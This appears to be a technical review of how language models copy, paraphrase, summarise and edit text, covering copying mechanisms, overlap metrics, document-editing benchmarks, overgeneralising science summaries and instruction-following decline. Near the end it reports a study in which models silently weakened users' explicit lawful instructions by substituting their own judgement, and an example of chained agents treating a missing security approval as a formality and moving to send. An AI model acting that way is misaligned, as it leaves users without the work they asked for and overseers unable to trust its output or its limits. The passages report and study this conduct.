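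To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, Wen and colleagues built strings of exactly 1,000 tokens by repeating a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 tokens, then flipped each token with a fixed probability. With a block of four, about 92% of the blocks survive intact at a flip rate of 2%, but only 32% do at 25%. For all three models in this test (GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen) and all four block lengths, accuracy fell as more blocks survived. Because flips add entropy, this means the models copied less predictable strings more accurately. A context-based method would produce this pattern, because flips make the surroundings of each token more distinctive.

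#### What small models learn

The weights of several of these models are not public, so Wen and colleagues looked for the mechanism in small transformers they trained themselves. Models trained on evenly mixed random strings copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on strings dominated by one symbol, which contain many more repeats. Models trained on unbalanced strings copied strings from all the test distributions almost perfectly up to the training length of 100 tokens, but failed on longer ones.

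The attention maps of a two-layer model show signs of both methods. In the first layer, some attention goes to the fixed tokens that mark where the source ends and the copy begins, which could provide positional information. Other attention goes to tokens at a constant distance, a pattern that Wen and colleagues associate with induction heads. On a string the model failed to copy, the second layer attended to the correct source token but also to nearby wrong tokens at regular intervals. On strings longer than those in training, the attention to the markers became fragmented.

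Wen and colleagues conclude that models mix the two methods, and that the position-based part is tied to the lengths seen in training. This is still a conjecture for the large models. It accounts for their weaknesses with length and repetition, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from attention weights in a much smaller model. Wen and colleagues also note that no theory fully explains why deeper RoPE models fail to copy.

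#### Giving text rows and columns

Their remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives every token a row number and a column number instead of a single position. A line break starts a new row. If the source is on one line and the copy on the next, each copied token is in the same column as its source, or a fixed number of columns away. The string's length no longer matters, and a single layer can copy the string.

One-layer models with 2D-RoPE, trained on strings of up to 100 tokens, perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times that length. Wen and colleagues also trained language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, then fine-tuned them on unbalanced binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the share of such strings that the 1.4-billion-parameter models copied exactly.

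| Position encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

The two models had similar average scores on common-sense questions, 45.9 with RoPE and 46.8 with 2D-RoPE. Comparing these two models is fairer than the comparison with GPT-5.5 and the other commercial models, which had no special training in copying.

2D-RoPE depends on line breaks. It lost most of its advantage when Wen and colleagues replaced the line break between source and copy with an asterisk, though a variant that learns where rows begin kept the advantage. Quoting from the middle of a document could be harder than these tests, because the distance in columns between a passage and its copy would vary between quotations.

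#### Why ordinary quotations are different

These results don't show that models fail as often when they quote ordinary text, because Wen and colleagues deliberately chose strings with many repeats. Three consecutive tokens in a binary string can form only eight patterns, so each pattern recurs many times in a string of 1,000. Most sequences of three or four words in a customer's complaint occur only once, so a context-based method finds the right place.

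Most quotations are also much shorter. If a model copied each token correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would copy 1,000 tokens without a mistake in only 37% of attempts, but a 20-token sentence in 98%. A model can therefore score low on long strings while getting very few tokens wrong.

Wen and colleagues set Gemini's reasoning to low and turned it off for DeepSeek and Qwen. They did not test whether more reasoning would help, or whether the models could do the task by writing a program.

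### Clauses, papers and keys

Models can also miscopy text that contains no deliberate repetition. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to find a specified passage in a long document and reproduce it exactly. The documents were contracts, scientific articles, program code and random sequences resembling security keys. The table gives the average share of exact copies for three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, with and without a decoding method called CopyGen.

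| Material | Models alone | With CopyGen |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 13.7% | 23.6% |
| Scientific passages | 62.3% | 86.4% |
| Code | 76.9% | 82.7% |
| Random keys | 54.5% | 88.4% |

The contract score also depends on whether the model chose the right clauses and put them in JSON, a structured format. A mistake in either counts as a failed copy. Fine-tuning on the tasks raised the contract average from 13.7% to 95.0%, which suggests that many of the original failures came from unfamiliarity with the task's requirements. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger model, scored 56% on contracts without fine-tuning.

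Some copying errors occur inside a passage. When copying a random key, one model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but got every surrounding character right. A change like that makes a key useless, and small changes can add up when a model edits the same document many times. Other errors occur at the end of the requested passage, where a model stops too soon or keeps copying past it. One model, asked for the full description of a laboratory procedure, stopped after the first sentence.

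Zhang and colleagues traced these errors to close decisions. For each token $x_j$ in the source, they computed the margin between its raw score $z_{x_j}$ and the highest score of any other token:

$$\Delta_j = z_{x_j} - \max_{v \neq x_j} z_v$$

At temperature 0, the model copies the source token if the margin is positive and writes something else if it is negative. Correctly copied tokens usually had large positive margins. Errors inside a passage typically had margins slightly below zero. When a model kept copying past the point where it should have stopped, the next source token often had a margin slightly above zero.

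CopyGen leaves the model unchanged and adds small trained components that influence which tokens are chosen. When the end of the output matches a stretch of the source, one component determines whether to start copying and another proposes how many tokens to copy. The model then scores the proposed tokens, and a third component adjusts each token's margin up or down. CopyGen accepts tokens until it reaches one whose adjusted margin is not positive. With Qwen3-8B on scientific passages, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median accepted copy was 140.

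Writing many tokens at once raised the average speed from 59 to 901 tokens per second. The gain in accuracy came from adjusting the margins. Without that step, Ministral-8B's average fell from 76.9% to 50.0%, almost exactly its score without CopyGen, and the two Qwen models also fell to about their original scores. A cruder rule that copied the longest matching continuation scored 0% on contracts and random keys because it could not detect where the requested passage ended.

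With CopyGen, the three models' average accuracy across the four materials rose from 51.9% to 70.3%. Fine-tuning without CopyGen gave 91.3%, and the two together gave 95.2%. An operator who can fine-tune a model on the exact task gains more accuracy from doing so than from using CopyGen.

### A separate output for copying

Godey and Artzi identify another difficulty at the end of the network. An ordinary model ends each step by converting its hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Even if attention has found the right token, this conversion still has to give it a high score.

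Their copy-paste models have a second output, which assigns a weight to every earlier position in the text. A token's copying probability is the total weight of the positions where it occurs. The model combines this with the ordinary probability:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{vocabulary}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

The network computes $\lambda$ for each token. Suppose the ordinary output gives the first token of TK48213 a probability of 0.40, the copying output gives it 0.95, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The combined probability is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.84. If nothing in the text is worth copying, the model can set $\lambda$ close to zero. It learns when to copy through ordinary next-token training, without any examples labelled as copies.

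Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the second output. On the test with repeated random tokens, using sequences of 2,048 tokens in total, an ordinary model did worse than a uniform guess over its vocabulary, while the corresponding copy-paste model predicted the repeated half almost perfectly. In sequences of 128 tokens, the copy-paste models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

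The benefit was largest in models whose attention covers only the nearest 256 tokens, where the second output provides the only direct access to earlier text. An ordinary model of this kind retrieved a seven-digit number from up to 64,000 tokens of filler 14.3% of the time, while the copy-paste version did so 99.4% of the time. For models with full attention, the success rate rose only from 49.7% to 54.8%.

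Godey and Artzi attribute the general improvement mainly to training. When a model makes a wrong prediction, the correction has to pass back from tens of thousands of vocabulary scores into a much smaller hidden state. In their smallest models, this step lost more than 99% of the correction's magnitude. The copying output scores positions in the text instead of the whole vocabulary, and it preserved up to 85% of its own correction early in a text. When they stopped the copying output's corrections from reaching the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared.

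Godey and Artzi's test poses a different problem from the one in Wen's binary strings. Its random tokens come from a large vocabulary and rarely repeat by chance, so nearly every match is unique. The results therefore don't show whether a copying output would choose correctly between two identical stretches of text.

### Measuring copied text

Models also copy text that nobody asked them to quote, sometimes including words that an instruction forbade. Measuring this requires a comparison between the whole output and the whole prompt. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens. For an output $y$ of $m$ tokens and a prompt $x$, n-gram overlap is the share of $n$-token windows in the output that also occur somewhere in the prompt:

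$$\text{Overlap}_n(y, x) = \frac{\text{number of windows of } y \text{ found in } x}{m - n + 1}$$

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi introduced two related measures in 2018 for news summaries. Their method goes through the output from left to right. At each word, it finds the longest sequence starting there that also occurs in the source, records it as a fragment, and continues after it. If the word doesn't occur in the source at all, the method moves on to the next. With $|f|$ for the length of a fragment and $|y|$ for the length of the output,

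$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_f |f|, \qquad \text{Density} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_f |f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of the output's words that belong to fragments. Density is the average length of the fragment that a word belongs to, counting zero for words outside any fragment.

Suppose the customer writes, "Booking TK48213. Saver rate: no refund after booking. The drilling began at seven." The assistant replies in 20 words, "Sorry about the drilling. Booking TK48213 has our Saver rate, which means no refund after booking, so we cannot help."

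With capitals and punctuation ignored, the fragments are "the drilling", "booking TK48213", "Saver rate" and "no refund after booking". They contain 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 10 words, so coverage is 10/20 = 0.5. Density is (4 + 4 + 4 + 16)/20 = 1.4. Of the 18 three-word windows in the reply, only "no refund after" and "refund after booking" occur in the complaint, so the 3-gram overlap is 2/18, or 11%.

Unlike coverage, density and n-gram overlap depend on how the copied words are grouped. The table compares this reply with two others that also have 10 copied words out of 20.

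| Copied words | Coverage | Density | 3-gram overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| The reply above | 0.5 | 1.4 | 11% |
| One ten-word quotation | 0.5 | 5.0 | 44% |

High coverage with low density can simply mean that two texts on the same subject use the same vocabulary. High density means long quotations.

### Copying in reasoning traces

A model may write a long reasoning trace full of text copied from the prompt before giving a customer a one-word answer. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much seven models copied from the prompt while reasoning. The test problems needed 10 to 20 steps of arithmetic, and the relevant numbers were scattered through a lot of irrelevant numerical text.

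With prompts of 8,000 tokens, 3-gram overlap ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Overlap rose with prompt length for every model. At 64,000 tokens, it had risen from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus.

Part of that rise could be due to chance, since a longer prompt contains more distinct three-token sequences and even an unchanged trace would match more of them. Chance is much less likely to explain ten-token matches, and at 64,000 tokens, 52.7% of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning also appeared in the prompt.

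Traces with more copying reached correct answers less often. For DeepSeek V3.2 at 64,000 tokens, accuracy was 55% to 64% when 10-gram overlap was below 0.4. Above that level, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the average trace grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The pattern also held among problems that needed the same number of steps, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it. But the correlation alone can't rule out that a model copies more because it has already lost track of the problem.

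Copying sometimes prevents a model from answering. In one test, a model had to find the three most frequent words in a long list of made-up words. It copied the list into its reasoning until it had used all 16,384 tokens available and never answered.

Fang and colleagues knew which parts of each arithmetic prompt contained the necessary facts, so they could measure separately how much each model copied from those parts and from the rest. DeepSeek copied more of the necessary facts and less of everything else when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. Five of the six other models also copied more selectively when they were right. Claude was the exception, but it copied too little for the comparison to mean much.

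Fang and colleagues then trained three Qwen3.5 models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward for a trace $y$ was

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.1 \cdot \text{Overlap}_3(y, x_{\text{needed}}) - 0.3 \cdot \text{Overlap}_3(y, x_{\text{rest}})$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy on four other benchmarks, with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens.

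| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 78.5% |
| Plus reward for copying needed text | 73.4% |
| Plus penalty for copying other text | 72.0% |
| Plus both | 81.3% |

The penalty alone made the model less accurate, which Fang and colleagues attribute to its discouraging useful copying as well. The reward alone also did harm, probably because a model can earn it by copying everything. When trained with both, the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B model copied less than after training on correct answers only. Its 3-gram overlap fell from 35.7% to 27.0% on one benchmark and from 27.2% to 22.6% on another, and its traces became shorter. On prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, the combined reward raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.6 points across the three models.

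### Overlap and influence

Overlap measures how much of the prompt's wording appears in the output, but as the merger example showed, shared wording doesn't prove that the prompt influenced it. The shared words may be a stock phrase or something the model learned in training.

One check is to compare the reply with a similar complaint that the model never received. If the overlap is almost as high as with the original complaint, most of it comes from shared vocabulary and stock phrases. Testing whether a particular passage influenced the reply still requires an ablation, such as changing TK48213 to another number and seeing whether the number in the reply changes too.

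Text copied into a reasoning trace may have no effect on the final answer. A model could copy out the customer's whole account of the drilling and then decide on the refund from the Saver line alone. Deleting the account from the prompt would then change the trace but not the answer of "No".

Low overlap doesn't rule out influence either, since the model may have reworded a passage or followed an instruction, such as the 80-word limit, without repeating its words.

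## Paraphrase, summary and editing

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text while changing its words. When the travel company's assistant turns an account of drilling from seven in the morning into "the building work", coverage and density are close to zero, but the complaint is still recognisable. Some of the meaning is lost, though, because the reply omits the early start, which may have been the customer's main grievance.

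Whether such a loss matters depends on what the user asked for. Someone who requests a summary accepts losing detail and can look it up in the original, but someone who asks a model to sort a spreadsheet or reformat a contract expects to lose nothing and often has no time to check every line. A summary can also omit something its reader did not agree to lose, such as the words "in some patients" that limited a medical finding. Finding these losses requires scoring whether two texts mean the same thing, which is harder than counting copied words.

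### Scoring sameness of meaning

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses the example of a recipe that calls for 200 g of butter. A model can change this to 0.2 kg without altering the recipe, but changing it to 800 g ruins it.

Changing "200 g" to "800 g" ruins a recipe, while changing it to "0.2 kg" is harmless, but overlap measures rate the first as the smaller change. Levenshtein distance, for example, is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The first change takes one replacement and the second takes four edits, so in a recipe of 2,000 characters, the ruined version is 99.95% similar to the original and the harmless one is 99.8% similar.

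Embedding similarity copes better with changes of wording. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, and texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score for two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

This can match "drilling" with "building work". But one vector represents the whole recipe, so a single wrong digit hardly changes its direction.

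A question-answering check compares the answers that the two texts provide to a list of questions about the original. Asking "How much butter?" reveals the error, but the check misses any fact that nobody asked about. If a model answers the questions, it may also supply a missing fact from its training. A related measure, BLANC, instead tests how much a summary helps a model fill in blanked-out parts of the source.

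Laban and colleagues parse documents into structured facts. For recipes, their program extracts the ingredients with their quantities and units, the steps and the tips. It then compares the facts from the two versions, with ingredients counting for 40% of the score, steps 40% and tips 20%. Converting grams to kilograms or reordering the ingredients doesn't lower the score. But every type of document needs its own parser, which misses whatever its programmer didn't think to extract.

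Choosing the weights also requires judgement. Suppose a recipe has eight equally weighted ingredients and a wrong quantity scores zero. The 800 g of butter would then lower the score by 5 points out of 100, even though it makes the dish inedible. Laban and colleagues calibrated their weights by removing parts of documents and checking that the score fell in proportion, so the score reflects how much content was lost and only loosely how much harm was done.

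They also compared generic measures with their parsers on 9,851 documents that models had edited. The best measure, GPT-5.4 judging equivalence, had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parser scores, where 1 means the same order. Among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length had changed by no more than a fifth, its correlation fell to 0.47, and overlap measures reached about 0.40. Overlap measures tended to give low scores to harmless changes, while embeddings and model judges gave overly high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Because the comparison treats the parser scores as correct, it can't reveal the parsers' mistakes.

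### Editing a document there and back

Even with a good measure of similarity, testing an editor normally requires a correct answer to compare its work with. Laban and colleagues avoid needing one in their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, by asking for an edit and then for its reverse. One task asks the model to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. It then asks a new session, with no memory of the first, to merge those files in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger.

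In symbols, a model $M$ receives a document $s$ with a forward instruction $x^{\rightarrow}$, and then its own result with the backward instruction $x^{\leftarrow}$. The score is the similarity between the original and what comes back:

$$\text{score} = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}), \qquad \hat{s} = M\big(M(s; x^{\rightarrow}); x^{\leftarrow}\big)$$

The benchmark has 310 work environments from 52 fields, including crystallography, music notation, subtitles and recipes. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the edits don't require. A full test, or relay, consists of ten round trips (20 interactions), each starting from the result of the last. Laban and colleagues ran it on 19 models. The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of them.

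| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a short test would have missed much of the difference between models.

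Most round trips did little damage and a few did a lot, so the average loss of 25% is not necessarily what a typical document loses. In 62% of relays with Gemini and 45% with GPT-5.4, no round trip lost 10 points or more. Drops of that size account for more than 80% of the total loss for every model. A user who finds the first few edits clean therefore has little assurance about the next one.

The loss slows as the relay continues. If every round trip had removed the same share of the score as the first, GPT-5.4 would have ended at 56 instead of 71.5. This is partly because most environments have fewer than ten edits, so some edits recur within a relay. In a separate test with one environment per field, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating a single edit ten times, but 66.9 after rotating through different edits. Even so, when Laban and colleagues extended the relay to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's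 score fell to 58.7 and was still declining.

#### Which documents suffer

Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning it essentially intact. Laban and colleagues link the models' strength in code to training, because a program can check code automatically and reward a model for getting it right. Gemini, the best model overall, reached 98 points in only 11 of the 52 fields.

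Models also did slightly better on documents with many repeated phrases and slightly worse on natural prose. Wen and colleagues found that repetition makes copying harder, but the two kinds of repetition differ. A table of chemical records repeats its field names around entries that are mostly distinct, so a model can still locate its position in the text, which it can't easily do in a long string made up of only two symbols.

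GPT-5.4 scored lower on longer documents. In five fields where Laban and colleagues could shorten a document without spoiling it, the model's final score was 91.4 points on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Leaving out the irrelevant documents raised the final scores of four GPT models by 3 to 8 points.

#### Deletion and corruption

A document can lose content because something is missing or because something is wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements such as ingredients or ledger entries. If the original has $n$ elements, the returned document has $\hat{n}$, and the similarity score is $s$, then

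$$\text{deletion} = 1 - \min\!\left(\frac{\hat{n}}{n}, 1\right), \qquad \text{corruption} = \min\!\left(\frac{\hat{n}}{n}, 1\right) - s$$

If a model returns a recipe with nine of its ten ingredients and the recipe scores 0.7, it has lost 0.1 to deletion and 0.2 to corruption. For the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 22% to 27%. The stronger models do less damage, but a larger share of it is corruption, which is hard to spot because changing a figure leaves the document the same length.

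The size of this difference depends on the method. If a model drops the butter and invents an ingredient in its place, the number of ingredients doesn't change, so the formula records only corruption. When Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures instead, deletion accounted for 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 43% of GPT-4o's, a much narrower gap.

#### The dispute over tools

In the main test, models had to write out the whole edited document. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code. All four scored lower with the tools, by 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

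In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the programmer Simon Willison objected that this setup lacked the commands coding agents use to replace or insert specific text. Reading a file and writing it all out again is the same risky procedure with an extra step. The models could have made targeted replacements by running Python, but GPT-5.4 ran code for only 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10%. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from the same research group, acknowledges that the setup was simplified and doesn't represent commercial systems built for particular workflows. The experiment is good evidence that file access alone doesn't help, but only weak evidence about agents with proper editing commands.

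Targeted editing protects the rest of a text, but passages that depend on the edit may then be out of date. *EditPropBench* (2026) measures this in scientific manuscripts. Suppose a user corrects a sample size from 40 to 50. The sentence that states the size must change, and so must a later sentence about "the other half, 20 people", but a sentence about the study's location must not. The benchmark reports separate rates for direct changes made, dependent changes made, and protected sentences damaged. *LEDGER* (2026) handles dependent changes by retrieving only the passages linked to an edit. It achieved 76% consistency, compared with 56% for a baseline, and used about 1,500 tokens per edit regardless of document size.

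#### Limits of the round trip

A round trip can't show whether the edit or its reversal caused an error. It can also overstate how well a model did, because a half-finished edit is easier to undo. Laban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check 12,409 steps. It rated 94% of them as fully or partly attempted, but 17% were only partial, so the published scores may be somewhat too high.

In other respects the test is harsher than ordinary work. Few people ask for ten elaborate edits and their reversals without looking at the document in between, and Microsoft notes that real systems often add checks and human review. The method excludes edits with no unique reverse, such as "improve the style", and edits that discard content, so it does not test summaries.

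The newest GPT model in the study dates from March 2026. In the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the final score rose from 14.7 to 71.5, so current models probably lose less than 25%. The same types of failure may persist even as the losses shrink. In *DocOps*, a benchmark published in July 2026, agents most often failed by accepting a document because it looked right, without checking the details that the task depended on. Other agents completed the requested edit but broke formulas, bookmarks or protected text elsewhere in the file.

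### What summaries leave out

A summary has to omit most of its source, so it should be judged by whether it omits the right things. A model reading a long document may favour text in some positions over others, regardless of content.

By one measure, summaries favor the beginning of their sources only slightly. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with each part of their sources. The average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end, depending on the model and dataset. Similarity was at least 5% higher for the beginning than for the middle in only 4.0% to 7.6% of summaries. But a similarity score for a whole section barely changes when a summary omits one important fact.

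In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), models had to extract the evidence for their summaries from long documents, and the researchers located each extract in its source. Every model without special training took too little from the middle. The location of the important material doesn't explain this, because the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document, except in one dataset where they drew more on the end. Training on documents with shuffled sections could reduce the bias, but models trained this way cited evidence less well than those trained on unshuffled documents.

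Another way to separate position from importance is to present the same sources in a different order. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) does this with summaries of several videos. Order can determine whose views a reader gets. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which sorting tweets by dialect could make a summary favour whichever group came first. When a summary neglects the middle of a parliamentary debate, it neglects particular members' speeches. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examines this kind of exclusion.

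### Summaries that claim too much

Readers don't expect a summary's conclusion to be broader than the original's. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested 4,900 summaries by ten models for this kind of overgeneralization. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, and 100 full medical articles.

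They looked for three changes in the summaries. A summary could turn a statement about a measured group into one about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective". It could change a result from the past tense to the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" became "the drug reduces pain". It could also turn a finding into a recommendation. They classed a text with any of these features as having a generalised conclusion.

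Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. Llama 3.3 70B raised the share of texts with such conclusions by 69 to 73 percentage points, while the change for the Claude models ranged from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 20. Several newer models did worse than older ones. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

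Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy made it overgeneralise more often when summarising medical abstracts. Of 100 abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. After a simple request, 65 of the summaries had one, compared with 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that a request for accuracy made overgeneralisation twice as likely, but the doubling is in the odds. For ChatGPT-4o, the odds rose from 65:35 to 80:20, a factor of 2.2, while the share of summaries with a generalised conclusion rose by a factor of only 1.2.

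Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not Claude, which did best on the abstracts. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* adds that the experts were writing for other experts, and that summaries for the public might be broader.

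A broader statement can still be correct, and a change of tense alone is often harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original had made the broader statement, not whether the evidence justified it. Someone who asked only for a summary would still want to know that it claimed more than the original. A statement such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" leaves open how many patients benefit, and *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements differently.

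### Rewording the same text many times

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) tested repeated paraphrasing by having models paraphrase their own paraphrases, starting from 1,400 sentences and 300 paragraphs in English and Chinese. Similarity to the original dropped at the first step and then changed little for most models, perhaps because later paraphrases started from text that was already in the model's preferred style. Similarity also rose and fell slightly in a two-step cycle.

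This matches the DELEGATE-52 result that repeating one edit does far less damage than rotating through several. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found a similar pattern when models translated a text into other languages and back. Adding more languages or models to the chain often increased the distortion, and long chains lost more of the original text than short ones.

A text's style holds up better than its content. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), texts passed through a chain of models working under the same instruction. People who evaluated the final texts found them more polished and credible than the originals, but the texts conveyed poorer factual information, fewer perspectives and less emotion. Readers who judge a text by how well it reads would therefore tend to prefer the version that had lost more.

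### Changes to what the user specified

Models also make unseen changes when they write something new from a user's specifications. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, and counted the replies that weakened or altered the user's instructions without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did this for 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Gemini 4 Neon the highest at 13.8%. Legal requests had the highest rates, 70.8% for the two Claude models and 19.9% for the rest.

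When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes over four turns, Claude admitted in 75.4% of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. Zeng and colleagues showed that a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, so these admissions don't establish why Claude made the changes. Such an admission also comes too late to help a user who has already sent the draft.

Sometimes a requirement stays in the text but loses its force. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies AI agents that pass work to one another through written notes. In one example, the task is to send a summary to a vendor, but a security review has not yet approved it. In the first note, the missing approval is a reason to stop. A later note still mentions it, but as a formality to complete afterwards, and the last agent tries to send the summary. Anyone checking the notes for an answer to "Has the review approved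 this?" would find the correct one, no, in every note. Only a question about what the agent may do, such as "Can the summary go out now?", would reveal the change.

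## How often instructions are ignored as their number grows

The travel company's system prompt has three instructions, but agents that act on a user's behalf often receive many more. AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark made from the prompts of real agent applications, averages 11.9 constraints per prompt. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of the field, reports that even the best model in that test fully followed fewer than 30% of the prompts. The model may still have satisfied most of the constraints, because a single violation is enough to fail the whole prompt.

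### Checking by program and by judge model

A program that checks for a word limit or a forbidden word always returns the same result for the same reply. For qualities such as politeness, researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that decides whether the reply follows the instruction. That question doesn't always have a definite answer. Kutomanov notes that experts who labelled replies for FollowBench, a benchmark with constraints on style and content, agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

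*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge model on instructions that a program can also check. The table gives the share of replies that followed every instruction, as measured by the judge model and by the program.

| Instructions in the prompt | Program | Judge model (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

A judge passes a bad reply only if it overlooks every violation in it. If GPT-4o never rejected a good reply and its mistakes were independent, these figures imply that it overlooked about 60% of violations with five instructions and 70% with ten. Vasileva (2026) gives a plausible reason in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*: judges also struggle with long lists of constraints, so they are least reliable where the models they judge fail most.

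Judges can also be too strict. The judge for SEQUOR, a benchmark of long conversations, rejected 11.5% of correct replies. Newer judges with detailed criteria can do much better. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge agents' compliance three times and took the majority verdict. Human reviewers audited 200 agent runs and agreed with every verdict they checked on whether an instruction was followed.

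### The arithmetic of joint success

If each of $k$ constraints holds with probability $q$, and failures are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

$$P(\text{all } k) = q^k$$

| Number of constraints | All hold if $q = 0.95$ | All hold if $q = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 81.8% |
| 80 | 1.7% | 44.8% |

If an assistant is given ten instructions and follows each one 95% of the time, it breaks at least one of them in 40% of its replies. If it is given 80, it would have to follow each one 99.1% of the time to follow them all in half of its replies.

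Harada and colleagues' results fit this formula well, provided $q$ is measured on prompts with the full list of instructions. GPT-4o followed 85% of its instructions when it had ten, and $0.85^{10}$ is 20%, close to the 21% of replies that followed all ten. When it had only one instruction, its success rate was 94%, which would have predicted 54%. Across the six models in this analysis, predictions for ten instructions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when $q$ came from single-instruction prompts, and by 2 points when it came from prompts with all ten.

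As the number of instructions grows, a model therefore becomes less likely to follow all of them, both because there are more to break and because it follows each one less reliably. One rule in Harada and colleagues' programming test limited the length of each line of code. When this was the only style rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. With five other style rules, none of which contradicted it, the rates fell to 2% and 20%, although the code worked about as often as before.

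### From one constraint to twelve

Vasileva's experiment, published in August 2026, is the most detailed measurement of this decline. Each prompt asked for a short text that met 1 to 12 constraints, which a generator selected from 36 types. These included avoiding a letter, using certain words, writing an exact number of paragraphs and making each sentence longer than the last. The generator discarded contradictory combinations, which made up about 98% of those with twelve constraints. Fifteen models answered at temperature 0, and programs ran 369,753 checks on the answers.

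Averaged over the models, the share of individual constraints satisfied was close to

$$\text{rate}(k) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each added constraint left 92.2% of the previous rate. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. At eight constraints it gives 40.8%, against a measured 40.7%.

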